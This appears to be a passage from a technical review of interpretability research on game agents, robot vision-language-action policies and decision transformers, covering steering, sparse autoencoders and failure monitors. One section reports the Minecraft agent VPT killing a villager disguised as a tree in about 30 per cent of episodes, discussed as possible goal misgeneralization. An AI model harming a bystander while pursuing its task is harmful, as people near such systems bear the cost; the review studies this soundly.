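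Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied how VPT keeps track of such a long task. For each past frame, they took the highest attention weight from any of the 64 heads. The agent always attended to the last three or four frames and to a few older key-frames, such as the moment a block broke or a message announced an achievement. The researchers suggest that the key-frames let the agent recognise which stage of the task it has reached, but they call this speculative. When they cleared its memory at every step, VPT barely managed to chop one log. This shows that VPT needs its memory, but testing whether it needs the key-frames would require hiding only those frames.

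Jucys and colleagues also zeroed 8,192 attention outputs, one at a time, in each frame of a 15-second recording. This affected the probability of an attack only in frames where that probability was not already close to 0 or 100 per cent.

### The villager under the leaves

VPT normally begins an episode by walking to the nearest tree and chopping it. The researchers tested whether something that only looked like a tree would trigger the same behaviour by placing a villager in brown clothes under leaves and logs, with invisible barriers to keep it still. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, VPT killed the villager, which takes about 20 punches. It sometimes attacked villagers who could move, but stopped when they ran away.

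Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. But VPT may have kept its usual goal of collecting wood and mistaken the villager for a trunk. The recorded episode fits this explanation, since VPT punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs. The experiment shows a dangerous mistake, but it does not locate a goal inside the network or show that the same features respond to villagers and trunks.

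The result also comes from a single trained network, and Jucys and colleagues expect that retraining could change its behaviour. In a preliminary test, they blocked every attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99 per cent. The agent did not attack the villager, but it later got stuck trying to dig through grass.

### How a robot policy is built

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has three main parts. A vision encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A language backbone, a transformer pretrained on images and text from the web, processes these vectors together with the words of the instruction. An action output then produces the movement. The robot carries it out, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

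Models differ in how they output actions. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, uses the backbone itself to write each movement as seven tokens, each of which selects one of 256 intervals. π0.5, with 3 billion parameters, has a separate transformer called an action expert, which reads from the backbone at every layer. It uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a sequence of movements. Developers fine-tune such models on recorded demonstrations. Many studies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten household tasks each.

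A feature for "cup" in a vision-language-action model (VLA) may come from the backbone's original training, before any robot data. Finding it does not show that robot training taught the concept, or that the robot uses it to move. Inherited features can still affect movement. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues in which a sparse autoencoder trained on text could steer a VLA's gripper.

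Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, used the backbone's vocabulary to find directions for steering. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Projecting this vector onto the vocabulary shows which words it promotes, so a researcher can select neurons related to a concept such as speed and fix their activations at a chosen value. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a related model that outputs actions as tokens, this changed the arm's speed and how high it lifted objects. The study included a physical UR5 arm. The results suggest that some word meanings remain connected to movement after robot training, although it is easier to change how fast the robot does a task than which task it does.

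### One task replayed in another

Grant and colleagues compared five vision-language-action models (VLAs) over more than 420,000 simulated runs. In their main experiment, they recorded a model's activations while it performed task A, then inserted them at every timestep while it processed a different scene and the instruction for task B. The robot might look for object A in the new scene if the activations represented an abstract goal, but would reach for the place where object A used to be if they represented a movement.

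To measure which task the actions resembled, the researchers compared cosine similarities:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action after the insertion, and $a_t^A$ and $a_t^B$ are the ordinary actions in the two tasks. The table gives the share of timesteps at which $a_t$ is closer to $a_t^A$ than to $a_t^B$, leaving out near-ties.

| Model | Runs | Timesteps closer to task A | Success at task B |
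|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The abstract describes the π0.5 figure as a share of episodes, but the formula counts timesteps. For X-VLA, 60 per cent of timesteps were near-ties, so its score is less conclusive than it looks.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn movements bound to fixed coordinates. The insertion is a weak test of this claim in π0.5. They replaced the activations at every action position in layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Hardly any computation remains after that, so the model would probably output the recorded movement even if its earlier layers had located the objects correctly.

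The same problem affects their tests on a physical UR10e arm. Inserted activations made the arm perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random vectors of the same size did so in 1 of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials with the insertion, but went to the object's new position without it. The late activations therefore encode a movement to a fixed place, but the policy can compute a different movement when the object moves.

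Behavioural tests give better evidence of memorised movements. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which small changes to object positions reduced OpenVLA's success to zero on all LIBERO tasks and π0.5's to at most 38 per cent. These failures show that the policies depend heavily on familiar layouts, though difficulty recognising or locating the objects could be part of the cause.

### When the instruction matters

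Grant and colleagues also gave the models an empty instruction. The tasks in LIBERO's Object suite have clear visual cues, but the scenes in its Goal suite do not show which task the user wants.

| Model | Object suite, correct instruction | Object suite, empty | Goal suite, correct instruction | Goal suite, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
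| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

Agents that act from camera images rely on the instruction mainly when the image leaves the task open. SmolVLA is an exception, because its success rate on the Object suite fell from 89.2 per cent to zero. When π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

Linear probes could still identify the type of instruction with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so the models encode differences that often have little effect on their actions. Editing the backbone's activations at the instruction's positions provides better evidence that it represents the goal. These edits made four of the five models choose the right task with no instruction, while random edits and edits for another task did not. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching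 and related methods to examine how the action decoders of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 process changed instructions.

### Features tied to a grasp

A researcher can often name a language model's feature by reading the texts on which it is active. A robot policy outputs movements instead, so *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ties features to events in the robot's behaviour. The method starts by picking as few points as possible such that straight lines between them stay close to the gripper's whole path. If the gripper descends to a bowl, closes and rises, a single straight line cannot describe the movement, so one of these points falls near the grasp.

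The method then groups similar moments from different runs of a task, using the camera images, the position and state of the gripper, and how far the run has progressed. It keeps groups that occur in at least half the runs, then checks how each SAE feature's strength changes around the event. A feature that switches on when the gripper closes and then stays on would match a "step up", and one that is active only briefly, a "pulse". The method can miss events that do not alter the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

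Jin and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features one at a time while the policy ran LIBERO tasks. They compared these features with ones that were simply very active around the events and with ones chosen at random.

| Where the features were removed | Unedited success | Event features | Most active near events | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 68.7% |
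| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 88.3% |

Only the OpenVLA result clearly supports selecting features by event. In π0.5's backbone, removing one feature had little effect, perhaps because others carry similar information. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing its task. Removing features also harmed other tasks in the same suite about as much as the task the researchers had selected them for. The features may therefore support general arm movements, even though they change at a particular event.

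SAEs can also disrupt a policy. One SAE explained 99.9 per cent of the variance at layer 16 of OpenVLA, but replacing the activations with its reconstruction reduced success from 68 per cent to zero. A small error can move an action token into the wrong interval, and the mistakes add up as the robot moves. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept at least 95 per cent of its runs successful in similar tests. But when Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on the average of π0.5's 50 action tokens, success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, even though the SAEs reconstructed these averages well.

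### From an activation to a higher lift

In one experiment, Jin and colleagues changed how high π0.5 lifted a bowl in simulation. They took an activation $h$ of 1,024 numbers from layer 5 of the action expert. The SAE's encoder turned it into a list of feature strengths $z$, and the researchers multiplied the strength of one feature $i$ by a factor $\alpha$. They then decoded the original and edited lists and added the difference to the activation:

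$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z) = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Suppose that the feature has a strength of 4 and $\alpha$ is 1.5. The edit then adds $2d_i$. If the feature is inactive, nothing changes. Adding only the difference also keeps the part of the activation that the SAE cannot reconstruct.

The remaining layers process $h'$ as usual and produce a sequence of movements, which the simulated arm carries out. The policy then receives a new camera image, and the researchers apply the same factor to the new activations. With $\alpha = 1.5$, changing one feature raised the maximum height of the bowl by 6.1 centimetres on average in a Goal task, and all 30 trials succeeded. Changing another feature raised it by 7.2 centimetres in a Spatial task, and all 20 trials succeeded.

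These edits changed the movement without preventing the robot from finishing. But Jin and colleagues had screened three ranked and three random features for each task, and the feature that worked in the Goal task came from the random group. The event ranking was therefore not needed to find it. The experiment also covers only two tasks, so it does not show that either feature represents height in general.

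The researchers instructed a fine-tuned π0.5 controlling a real Mobile ALOHA arm to approach red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features in the last layer moved the arm further from the requested chips but did not reliably redirect it to the other colour. Effects in earlier layers were noisier. The researchers kept the edits small because strong ones had made the arm unstable in simulation.

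### Steering towards successful runs

SAE steering usually requires someone to choose a feature. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, instead use a record of which runs succeeded. They collect activations from successful and failed runs and build a matrix called a conceptor from each set:

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

Here $R$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and the setting $a$ controls how much the conceptor keeps. A direction with variance $\lambda$ has weight $\lambda/(\lambda + a^{-2})$. If $a = 1$, a direction with variance 4 has weight 0.8, and one with variance 0.25 has weight 0.2.

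To keep what is characteristic of success, the method combines the success conceptor with the opposite of the failure conceptor:

$$C_{\mathrm{steer}} = \big(C_{\mathrm{success}}^{-1} + (I - C_{\mathrm{failure}})^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a direction has weight 0.8 in successful runs. If its weight in failed runs is 0.2, the combined weight is about 0.67. If it is also 0.8 in failed runs, the combined weight is about 0.19. The method then multiplies the activation by $(1-\beta)I + \beta C_{\mathrm{steer}}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, this scales the direction by 0.83 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

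For each task, Miao and colleagues fitted the method and chose its settings using 15 runs, then tested it on 30 runs from new starting conditions. They compared it with three other methods: fine-tuning on the same 15 runs, adding a single direction that separates successes from failures, and scaling selected SAE features. The table gives average success rates for the version of COAST that uses a separate conceptor for each step of action generation.

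| Model and tasks | Unsteered | Fine-tuned | One direction | SAE | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 40% | 47% | 60% | 80% |
| π0.5, seven RoboCasa kitchen tasks | 40% | 31% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, the same kitchen tasks | 59% | 50% | 62% | 69% | 71% |
| π0.5, ten MetaWorld tabletop tasks | 69% | 53% | 79% | 77% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, the same tabletop tasks | 71% | 76% | 71% | 79% | 79% |

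The SAE baseline improved the average success rate in every row. COAST did much better than the baseline with π0.5 on LIBERO and MetaWorld, slightly better with GR00T, and no better with π0-FAST. Miao and colleagues used early checkpoints for LIBERO and MetaWorld because fully trained models rarely fail there, so steering may have partly made up for unfinished training in those tests.

COAST was also tested on a real robot, with three tasks and 15 trials per task, and had a reported average improvement of 40 per cent for π0.5. This test compared COAST only with unsteered policies, so it doesn't show whether COAST would beat SAE steering on a physical robot. COAST also doesn't identify what the successful runs have in common, which could be a better grasp, a different approach or steadier movement.

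Miao and colleagues also report that conceptors from one task can help with another. Some of these gains are inconsistent with the baselines in their main results. One task had a success rate of 80 per cent without steering, so it could gain at most 20 points, but its apparent gain from a transferred conceptor was 67 points. Either the transfer experiment used a different baseline or its results contain an error, so the numbers need checking.

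### Features with more than one dimension

An ordinary SAE feature has one direction and one strength, but the position of a gripper varies in three dimensions. An SAE may represent it with many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses block-sparse featurizers, in which each feature can have several coordinates. The activation becomes

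$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g,$$

where $z_g$ is a short list of numbers, usually three here, and $D_g$ contains as many directions. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, while the individual coordinates can distinguish, for instance, different positions of the gripper.

The study compared these features with SAEs trained on the same data, about 52 million activations from 45,344 robot episodes. In one test, the instruction named an object to put in a basket, and editing the features at the noun's position redirected the policy to another object. The test used three pairs of objects and 60 trials for each method.

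| What the policy did | SAE | Block-sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the other object | 88.3% | 100% |
| Grasped it | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Put it in the basket | 75.0% | 93.3% |

The researchers changed the positions of the objects and the basket in every trial, so the policy could not have produced these results by replaying one memorised movement. Editing the features changed which object the policy looked for, but the policy still had to find that object. These features may well come from the language backbone, since the edit works when applied in an early layer to a word of the instruction.

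The multi-dimensional method edited an average of 2.3 features in each direction, compared with 2.5 for the SAE. However, each of its features had three dimensions, so it could change more of the activation. SAEs did better when the edit changed the image tokens. On new scenes, they reproduced 97.3 per cent of the effect of activation patching, compared with 84.6 per cent for the standard block-sparse features. This test measured only the predicted movement, and the robot did not carry out the whole task under the edit.

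*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* also used a feature to find training data that taught a particular behaviour. The feature was active when π0.5 recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find similar moments in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. They then fine-tuned a new policy without training on the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38 per cent of the training tokens.

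They then closed the gripper by hand before it reached an object and timed how long the policy took to open it again. The average time rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds, compared with 4.34 seconds when they left out random moments instead. (The main text gives a rise from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds.) In normal trials, the new policy completed the task every time. Leaving out the moments selected with the feature thus weakened recovery without harming ordinary grasping, so the feature corresponded to a behaviour that occurs in many episodes.

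### Memorised scenes and general concepts

A feature that seems to track a robot picking up a bowl may respond only to the table and lighting in a few recordings. Swann and colleagues (2026) concluded that most SAE features in VLAs are memorised in this sense, and classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) discuss this work in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) similarly classifies features in VLAs and in world action models, a related type of robot policy, using measures such as the share of episodes in which a feature appears.

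Ahmed and colleagues argue that the result depends on how researchers train and name the features. Swann and colleagues had averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector, which mixes the image, the instruction and the action, whereas Ahmed and colleagues trained an SAE on each token separately. They chose names from a fixed list, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next", and kept a name only if it was right at least 90 per cent of the time on new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task not used to train the SAE or choose the names. Some names still held on that task, while individual neurons, random directions and an untrained copy of the policy produced none that did.

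This is good evidence that some features apply beyond a single scene. It is consistent with the finding that many others are memorised, because the method selects only features that pass its test. Comparing the model with an untrained copy also cannot show whether a concept came from robot training or from the pretrained backbone. A comparison with the backbone before robot training would be more informative.

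The researchers tested whether OpenVLA uses the named features by holding one at a high value throughout a run. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Applying the same edit to random directions or other features had little effect. In π0.5, this kind of edit moved the arm along the expected axis but in the opposite direction. Raising a feature named for movement in the positive $x$ direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. A feature can therefore predict a movement accurately even when strengthening it makes that movement less common.

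### Detecting a failure from its features

Ahmed and colleagues use the named features to monitor a policy while it runs. Their system, MIND, records whether each feature is active, how often it has been active over three periods of different lengths, and how often it has switched on or off. A linear model combines these numbers into a failure score, and the system raises an alarm when the score stays high for several frames. Because the score is a sum, the system can also list the concepts that contributed most.

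If the feature for "the gripper closes next" is active but the feature for "the gripper is near the bowl" is not, the robot may close its gripper on empty air. These features suggest that the policy started to close the gripper before it represented the gripper as near the bowl, though to someone watching only the robot, it could look as if the robot had misjudged where the bowl is.

The main baseline was a similar monitor that uses the full activations without naming any features. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance), followed by the share of successful runs with a false alarm.

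| Policy and task | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, simulated Object suite | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, simulated Goal suite | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

Naming the features reduced accuracy only slightly, but it did not clearly improve detection. In simulation, a simpler rule that raises an alarm when a run takes unusually long reacted 49 to 158 steps after a failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for detection with the named features.

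The real-robot results are too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Operators cut failing attempts short after about two seconds, which left few examples of failure for training. A variant that Ahmed and colleagues chose in advance did better on the stove task, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned the list of concepts into a short diagnosis but identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On the real robot, it was right in 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could score. It often mistook a failure to grasp the lid for a failure to put it down, because features for holding the lid were briefly active even when the hand was empty.

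## How far do findings from language models carry over?

Most of the broad findings about language models have a counterpart in games or control. The methods need more adjustment, because many assume a vocabulary, a single position that holds the answer, or an output that doesn't affect the next input.

| Finding in language models | Closest result in games or control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Many features correspond to linear directions | edits along such directions change OthelloGPT's moves | carries over |
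| Networks store more features than they have dimensions | large dictionaries exist, but nobody has shown that the networks need them | not tested |
| Some attention heads have specialised functions | one head in Leela links the squares of present and later moves | carries over |
| SAEs find readable features but miss or divide others | SAEs recover most of the Othello board, but seldom with one feature per square | carries over, faults included |
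| Sparse substitutes for layers reveal circuits | they explain parts of a few chess moves | carries over after changes |
| Activations represent future outputs | later moves affect the present one in Leela and the Sokoban network | carries over |

### Directions and superposition

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested linear directions in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Liu and Deng multiplied each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens that the feature should promote, and selected features whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". Removing one of these features changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a different feature of the same size at the same position changed the logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

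The Othello edits are a harder test than Liu and Deng's, which checked whether a feature promotes the tokens its direction points to. Editing a disc changes the right move predictions only if later layers compute the consequences of the edit. Only about a quarter of the Gemma features passed the test for coherent tokens, so a direction need not correspond to a word-like concept.

There is much less evidence for superposition in game models than in language models. OthelloGPT needs at most two independent directions per square to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", or 128 for the whole board, so the board state can fit in its 512-dimensional residual stream without superposition. It also detects more than 1,000 line patterns, but these could be spread across different layers and neurons. For the chess network BT4, each layer's sparse dictionary has 16,384 features, but the researchers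 chose that number, so it doesn't show whether the network uses superposition. In the Sokoban network, researchers could interpret 59 of the 96 channels individually, which suggests that its superposition is limited.

### Attention heads

The best-known specialised heads in language models are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict the token that followed it, as in the "Dursley" example. But Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that attention heads, like neurons, often have several unrelated functions, and that attention patterns can be misleading. Both warnings apply to game-playing models. Leela's head L12H12 seems to have a different function in puzzles where the first two moves go to different squares.

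### Sparse autoencoders against random ones

The most serious recent challenge to SAEs comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Top-K then recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

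The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. One kept its feature directions fixed at their random starting values, another kept its encoder fixed in the same way, and the third let each feature direction move only slightly from its starting value.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Baseline with random parts |
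|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting labelled concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is only partly random, because its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which leaves up to 36 per cent of their squared length free to change. Even so, the results show that good scores on these measures don't establish that an SAE has found the network's own features.

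The Othello and chess studies used a different control, an SAE trained on an untrained network. The low scores of that SAE show that the game network had learned the board, but not that an SAE needs to learn its directions to score well. Training an SAE with fixed random directions on OthelloGPT would test this, and a program could check every feature against the true board.

Other faults of language-model SAEs also appear in SAEs trained on game-playing models. An SAE may split a general concept into several narrow features, or a specific feature may take over some of the cases a general one should cover. The chess feature that combines a knight on f3 with a bishop on g4 fits this pattern, as does the low recall of many features in BT4.

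### Circuits and future outputs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., Anthropic, 2025) replaced a language model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and traced how features influence one another. It held the attention patterns fixed, so the method doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular token. In a chess model, the movement of information between squares is a large part of what needs explaining. The researchers who studied the chess model BT4 therefore built sparse replacements for its attention modules as well as its MLPs.

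A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyme words before writing the line that would end in one of them. Changing the features that represented these words changed the line. This closely resembles the Leela result, in which information about a later step also affects the present one. However, Claude writes the rhyme itself, whereas Leela outputs one move and chooses its next only after the opponent replies. Neither result shows that the model searches through alternatives.

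### What has to change in the methods

**Inputs without a vocabulary.** A language model's output matrix translates a direction into words. Its embedding matrix does the same for inputs, since it shows which words would activate a feature. A decision transformer for robot control receives a list of measurements $s$ instead, which a learned matrix $W_s$ maps into the residual stream. For a feature that reads direction $u$, the equivalent calculation is

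$$u^\top W_s,$$

which gives one weight per measurement. If the weights for height, speed and tilt are 2, 0 and −1, the feature responds to a robot that is high up and tilted little. This only works when the measurements have clear meanings and enter through a linear map. A camera image passes through a non-linear encoder, and its individual pixels mean little.

A linear action head maps a direction in the model's activations to a fixed change in movement. A policy such as π0.5 refines its movement over several steps, so a direction doesn't correspond to a single change in movement. Researchers have instead linked features to events such as a grasp.

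Liu and Deng also calculate how a feature changes the queries and keys of the next attention layer. This part of their method needs no vocabulary, so it should work unchanged on a decision transformer.

Bloom had to change all of MemoryDT's identical return-to-go (RTG) tokens together, which made it hard to tell which position mattered. Training a model that sees only the latest RTG would avoid this problem, and the older ones seem unnecessary in robot locomotion tasks. But the findings would then apply to that model, which might use the RTG differently from MemoryDT.

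In a GPT-style model, the vector at the last position determines the next token, so experiments can concentrate on that vector. No single position determines Leela's output, so a logit lens has to use all 64 squares, and a patching experiment has to cover the squares as well as the layers.

**Actions that change the input.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes inference with a decision transformer as closed-loop, because each action affects the state the model receives next. As a simplified example, suppose a policy chooses the right action 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of completing 200 steps without an error is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent. Accuracy on single steps doesn't determine success, because some policies recover from mistakes while others reach situations absent from their training data. Even a nearly perfect SAE reconstruction stopped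 OpenVLA from completing any task. A full test therefore has to run the modified policy for whole episodes.

### Decision transformers that start from language

If language and control models share mechanisms, weights trained on text should help a decision transformer. Reid, Yamada and Gu tested this in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022). They loaded pretrained weights, added new input maps for returns, states and actions, and trained the whole network on recorded trajectories. They used GPT-2 and a much smaller model, which had the same dimensions as an ordinary decision transformer and which they had trained on Wikipedia. The table gives average scores on nine robot locomotion datasets.

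| Starting weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | 80.1 |
| Text encoder of CLIP, trained to match captions with images | 76.3 |
| ImageGPT, trained to predict pixels | 3.7 |

Training was also faster with the Wikipedia model. On one dataset for the simulated walker, it took 43 minutes, compared with 3 hours 14 minutes with random weights. But Reid and colleagues used their own code for the pretrained models, while they took the ordinary model's scores from the original paper and timed its original code, so some of the difference may come from the implementation.

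Text pretraining gave the network a useful starting point, but the weights still needed adapting for control. Freezing the Wikipedia model's transformer layers and training only the new maps lowered the score on the "medium" Hopper dataset from 82.1 to 57.7.

In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) examined what the pre-trained weights contribute. GPT-2's activations changed considerably during training on Hopper, but most of its weights changed little. Its activations also contained less information about the trajectories than those of a network trained from random weights, so pre-training is unlikely to help by producing a better representation of the data.

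Takagi then reduced the context to a single timestep. GPT-2 scored 83.7 on Hopper, while the network with random weights scored −0.2, no better than random actions. Putting any one of GPT-2's blocks except the second into a random network sped up early learning. Since GPT-2 had also kept its typical attention distances, Takagi suggested that text pretraining provides "context-like information" that the model can use even without a history.

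This conclusion rests largely on Hopper and a single training run, so the randomly initialized network's failure on Hopper may partly reflect bad luck. With one timestep of context, GPT-2 and the random network had almost the same final scores on the walker, and the random network did slightly better on HalfCheetah. GPT-2 did learn faster on all three tasks.

### Does the text matter?

A later experiment found that pretraining can help even when the data does not resemble language. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used sequences from a random Markov chain with 100 states, in which each token depends only on the one before. Across 12 datasets, with 20 training runs each, the average score was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the Markov chain. The synthetic pretraining used a quarter as many updates as the Wikipedia pretraining.

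Making each token depend on two or five earlier tokens did not improve results further. Even pretraining on independent random tokens, which have no context to learn from, worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia. Synthetic pretraining also helped Conservative Q-Learning, which used a plain MLP without attention. Much of the benefit may therefore come from starting weights that are easier to train.

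*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) seems to conflict with the Markov chain study. It compared GPT-2 with models pretrained for fewer steps, pretrained on shuffled text, or not pretrained at all, and found that better text pretraining helps. The two results may be compatible, because this method freezes the pretrained attention layers and adapts them only through small added matrices, so it depends more on what those layers already do. In the Markov chain study, training could change the whole network.

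Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identified a specific inherited mechanism. An attention head compares the vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$ of two tokens through the product of its query and key weights:

$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = e_i A e_j^\top, \qquad A = W^q (W^k)^\top.$$

In three of the 12 heads in GPT-2's first layer, the diagonal entries of $A$ are all positive and on average more than eight times as large as the other entries. Suppose $A$ has 8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and two tokens have the vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1). The first token's score with itself is 8 × (1 + 1) = 16, and its score with the second is 8 × (1 − 1) = 0. Such a head, which Zhao and colleagues call a Markov head, attends strongly to the current token even when the embeddings are new and random.

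The heads kept this property after training on control tasks. Whether they help depends on how much the task needs memory:

| Task | Random weights | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with adjustable heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper "medium", score (higher is better) | 67.4 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Large PointMaze, steps to the goal (lower is better) | 195.3 | 257.3 | 203.0 |

Hopper's current state contains most of what the policy needs. In PointMaze, the agent sees its own position and the goal but not the walls, so it has to remember where it has been. The last column shows results with an added small network that sets the weight of each head. Using this network to suppress the Markov heads lowered the Hopper score to 70.8, which is good evidence that these heads account for much of the gain there.

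Markov heads would also explain Takagi's observation that GPT-2 learned Hopper without a history. However, language training does not always produce these heads. Zhao and colleagues found none in CLIP's text encoder or in GPT-J, a larger language model also trained to predict the next token, and both helped less than GPT-2 on Hopper "medium".

More recent comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. *DecisionLLM* (2026) reports higher returns in a maze task when a large network starts from pretrained language weights than when the same network starts from random weights. But Reid and colleagues had found that decision transformers trained from random weights tend to get worse as they grow, so a large network trained this way is a weak baseline.

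*Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a pretrained language model with a billion parameters both to read a task description and to choose actions. It also tests a decision transformer with 0.6 million parameters, trained from scratch and paired with CLIP's text encoder. On a set of robot arm tasks, this smaller model kept about 61 per cent of the full model's improvement over an earlier method. A billion-parameter network with frozen random weights did worse than the earlier method, even with small trainable additions. Much of the benefit in these tasks therefore seems to come from understanding the description, which a separate text encoder can provide.

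### From games to language

Work on non-language models has also influenced work on language models. In early 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a convolutional network that walks through mazes to a piece of cheese. When they subtracted the difference between its activations with and without the cheese, the agent largely ignored the cheese. Later that year they steered GPT-2 XL by adding differences between its activations on contrasting prompts. Kenneth Li, first author of the original OthelloGPT study, later shifted a language model's activations along directions found by probes to make its answers more truthful.

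Evaluation methods have been harder to transfer. Karvonen, who helped develop the board reconstruction score for Othello and chess, later led work on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs in language models. Korznikov and colleagues used SAEBench in their comparison with random baselines. SAEBench can test for chosen concepts such as sentiment, but language has no equivalent of the complete board to reconstruct.

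Weights learned from non-language sequences can also help with language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trained transformers on sequences from grids whose cells change according to their neighbours, then on text. The first stage improved language modelling and reasoning. Resetting the attention weights between the stages lost more of this benefit than resetting any other part, while the value of the MLP weights depended on how well the synthetic data matched the text. The first stage also produced many more heads that behave like induction heads than an untrained network has. This is more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than the decision transformer results, though an untrained network is a weak baseline for counting such heads.

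### Are toy models good test beds?

The argument for studying small models with known ground truth is that researchers can catch their mistakes. The first OthelloGPT study concluded that the board representation was non-linear, and other researchers could correct this because they could relabel every square exactly. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition with a Fourier transform, a method researchers understood only afterwards. Korznikov and colleagues could measure how many features their SAEs missed only because they had created the features themselves.

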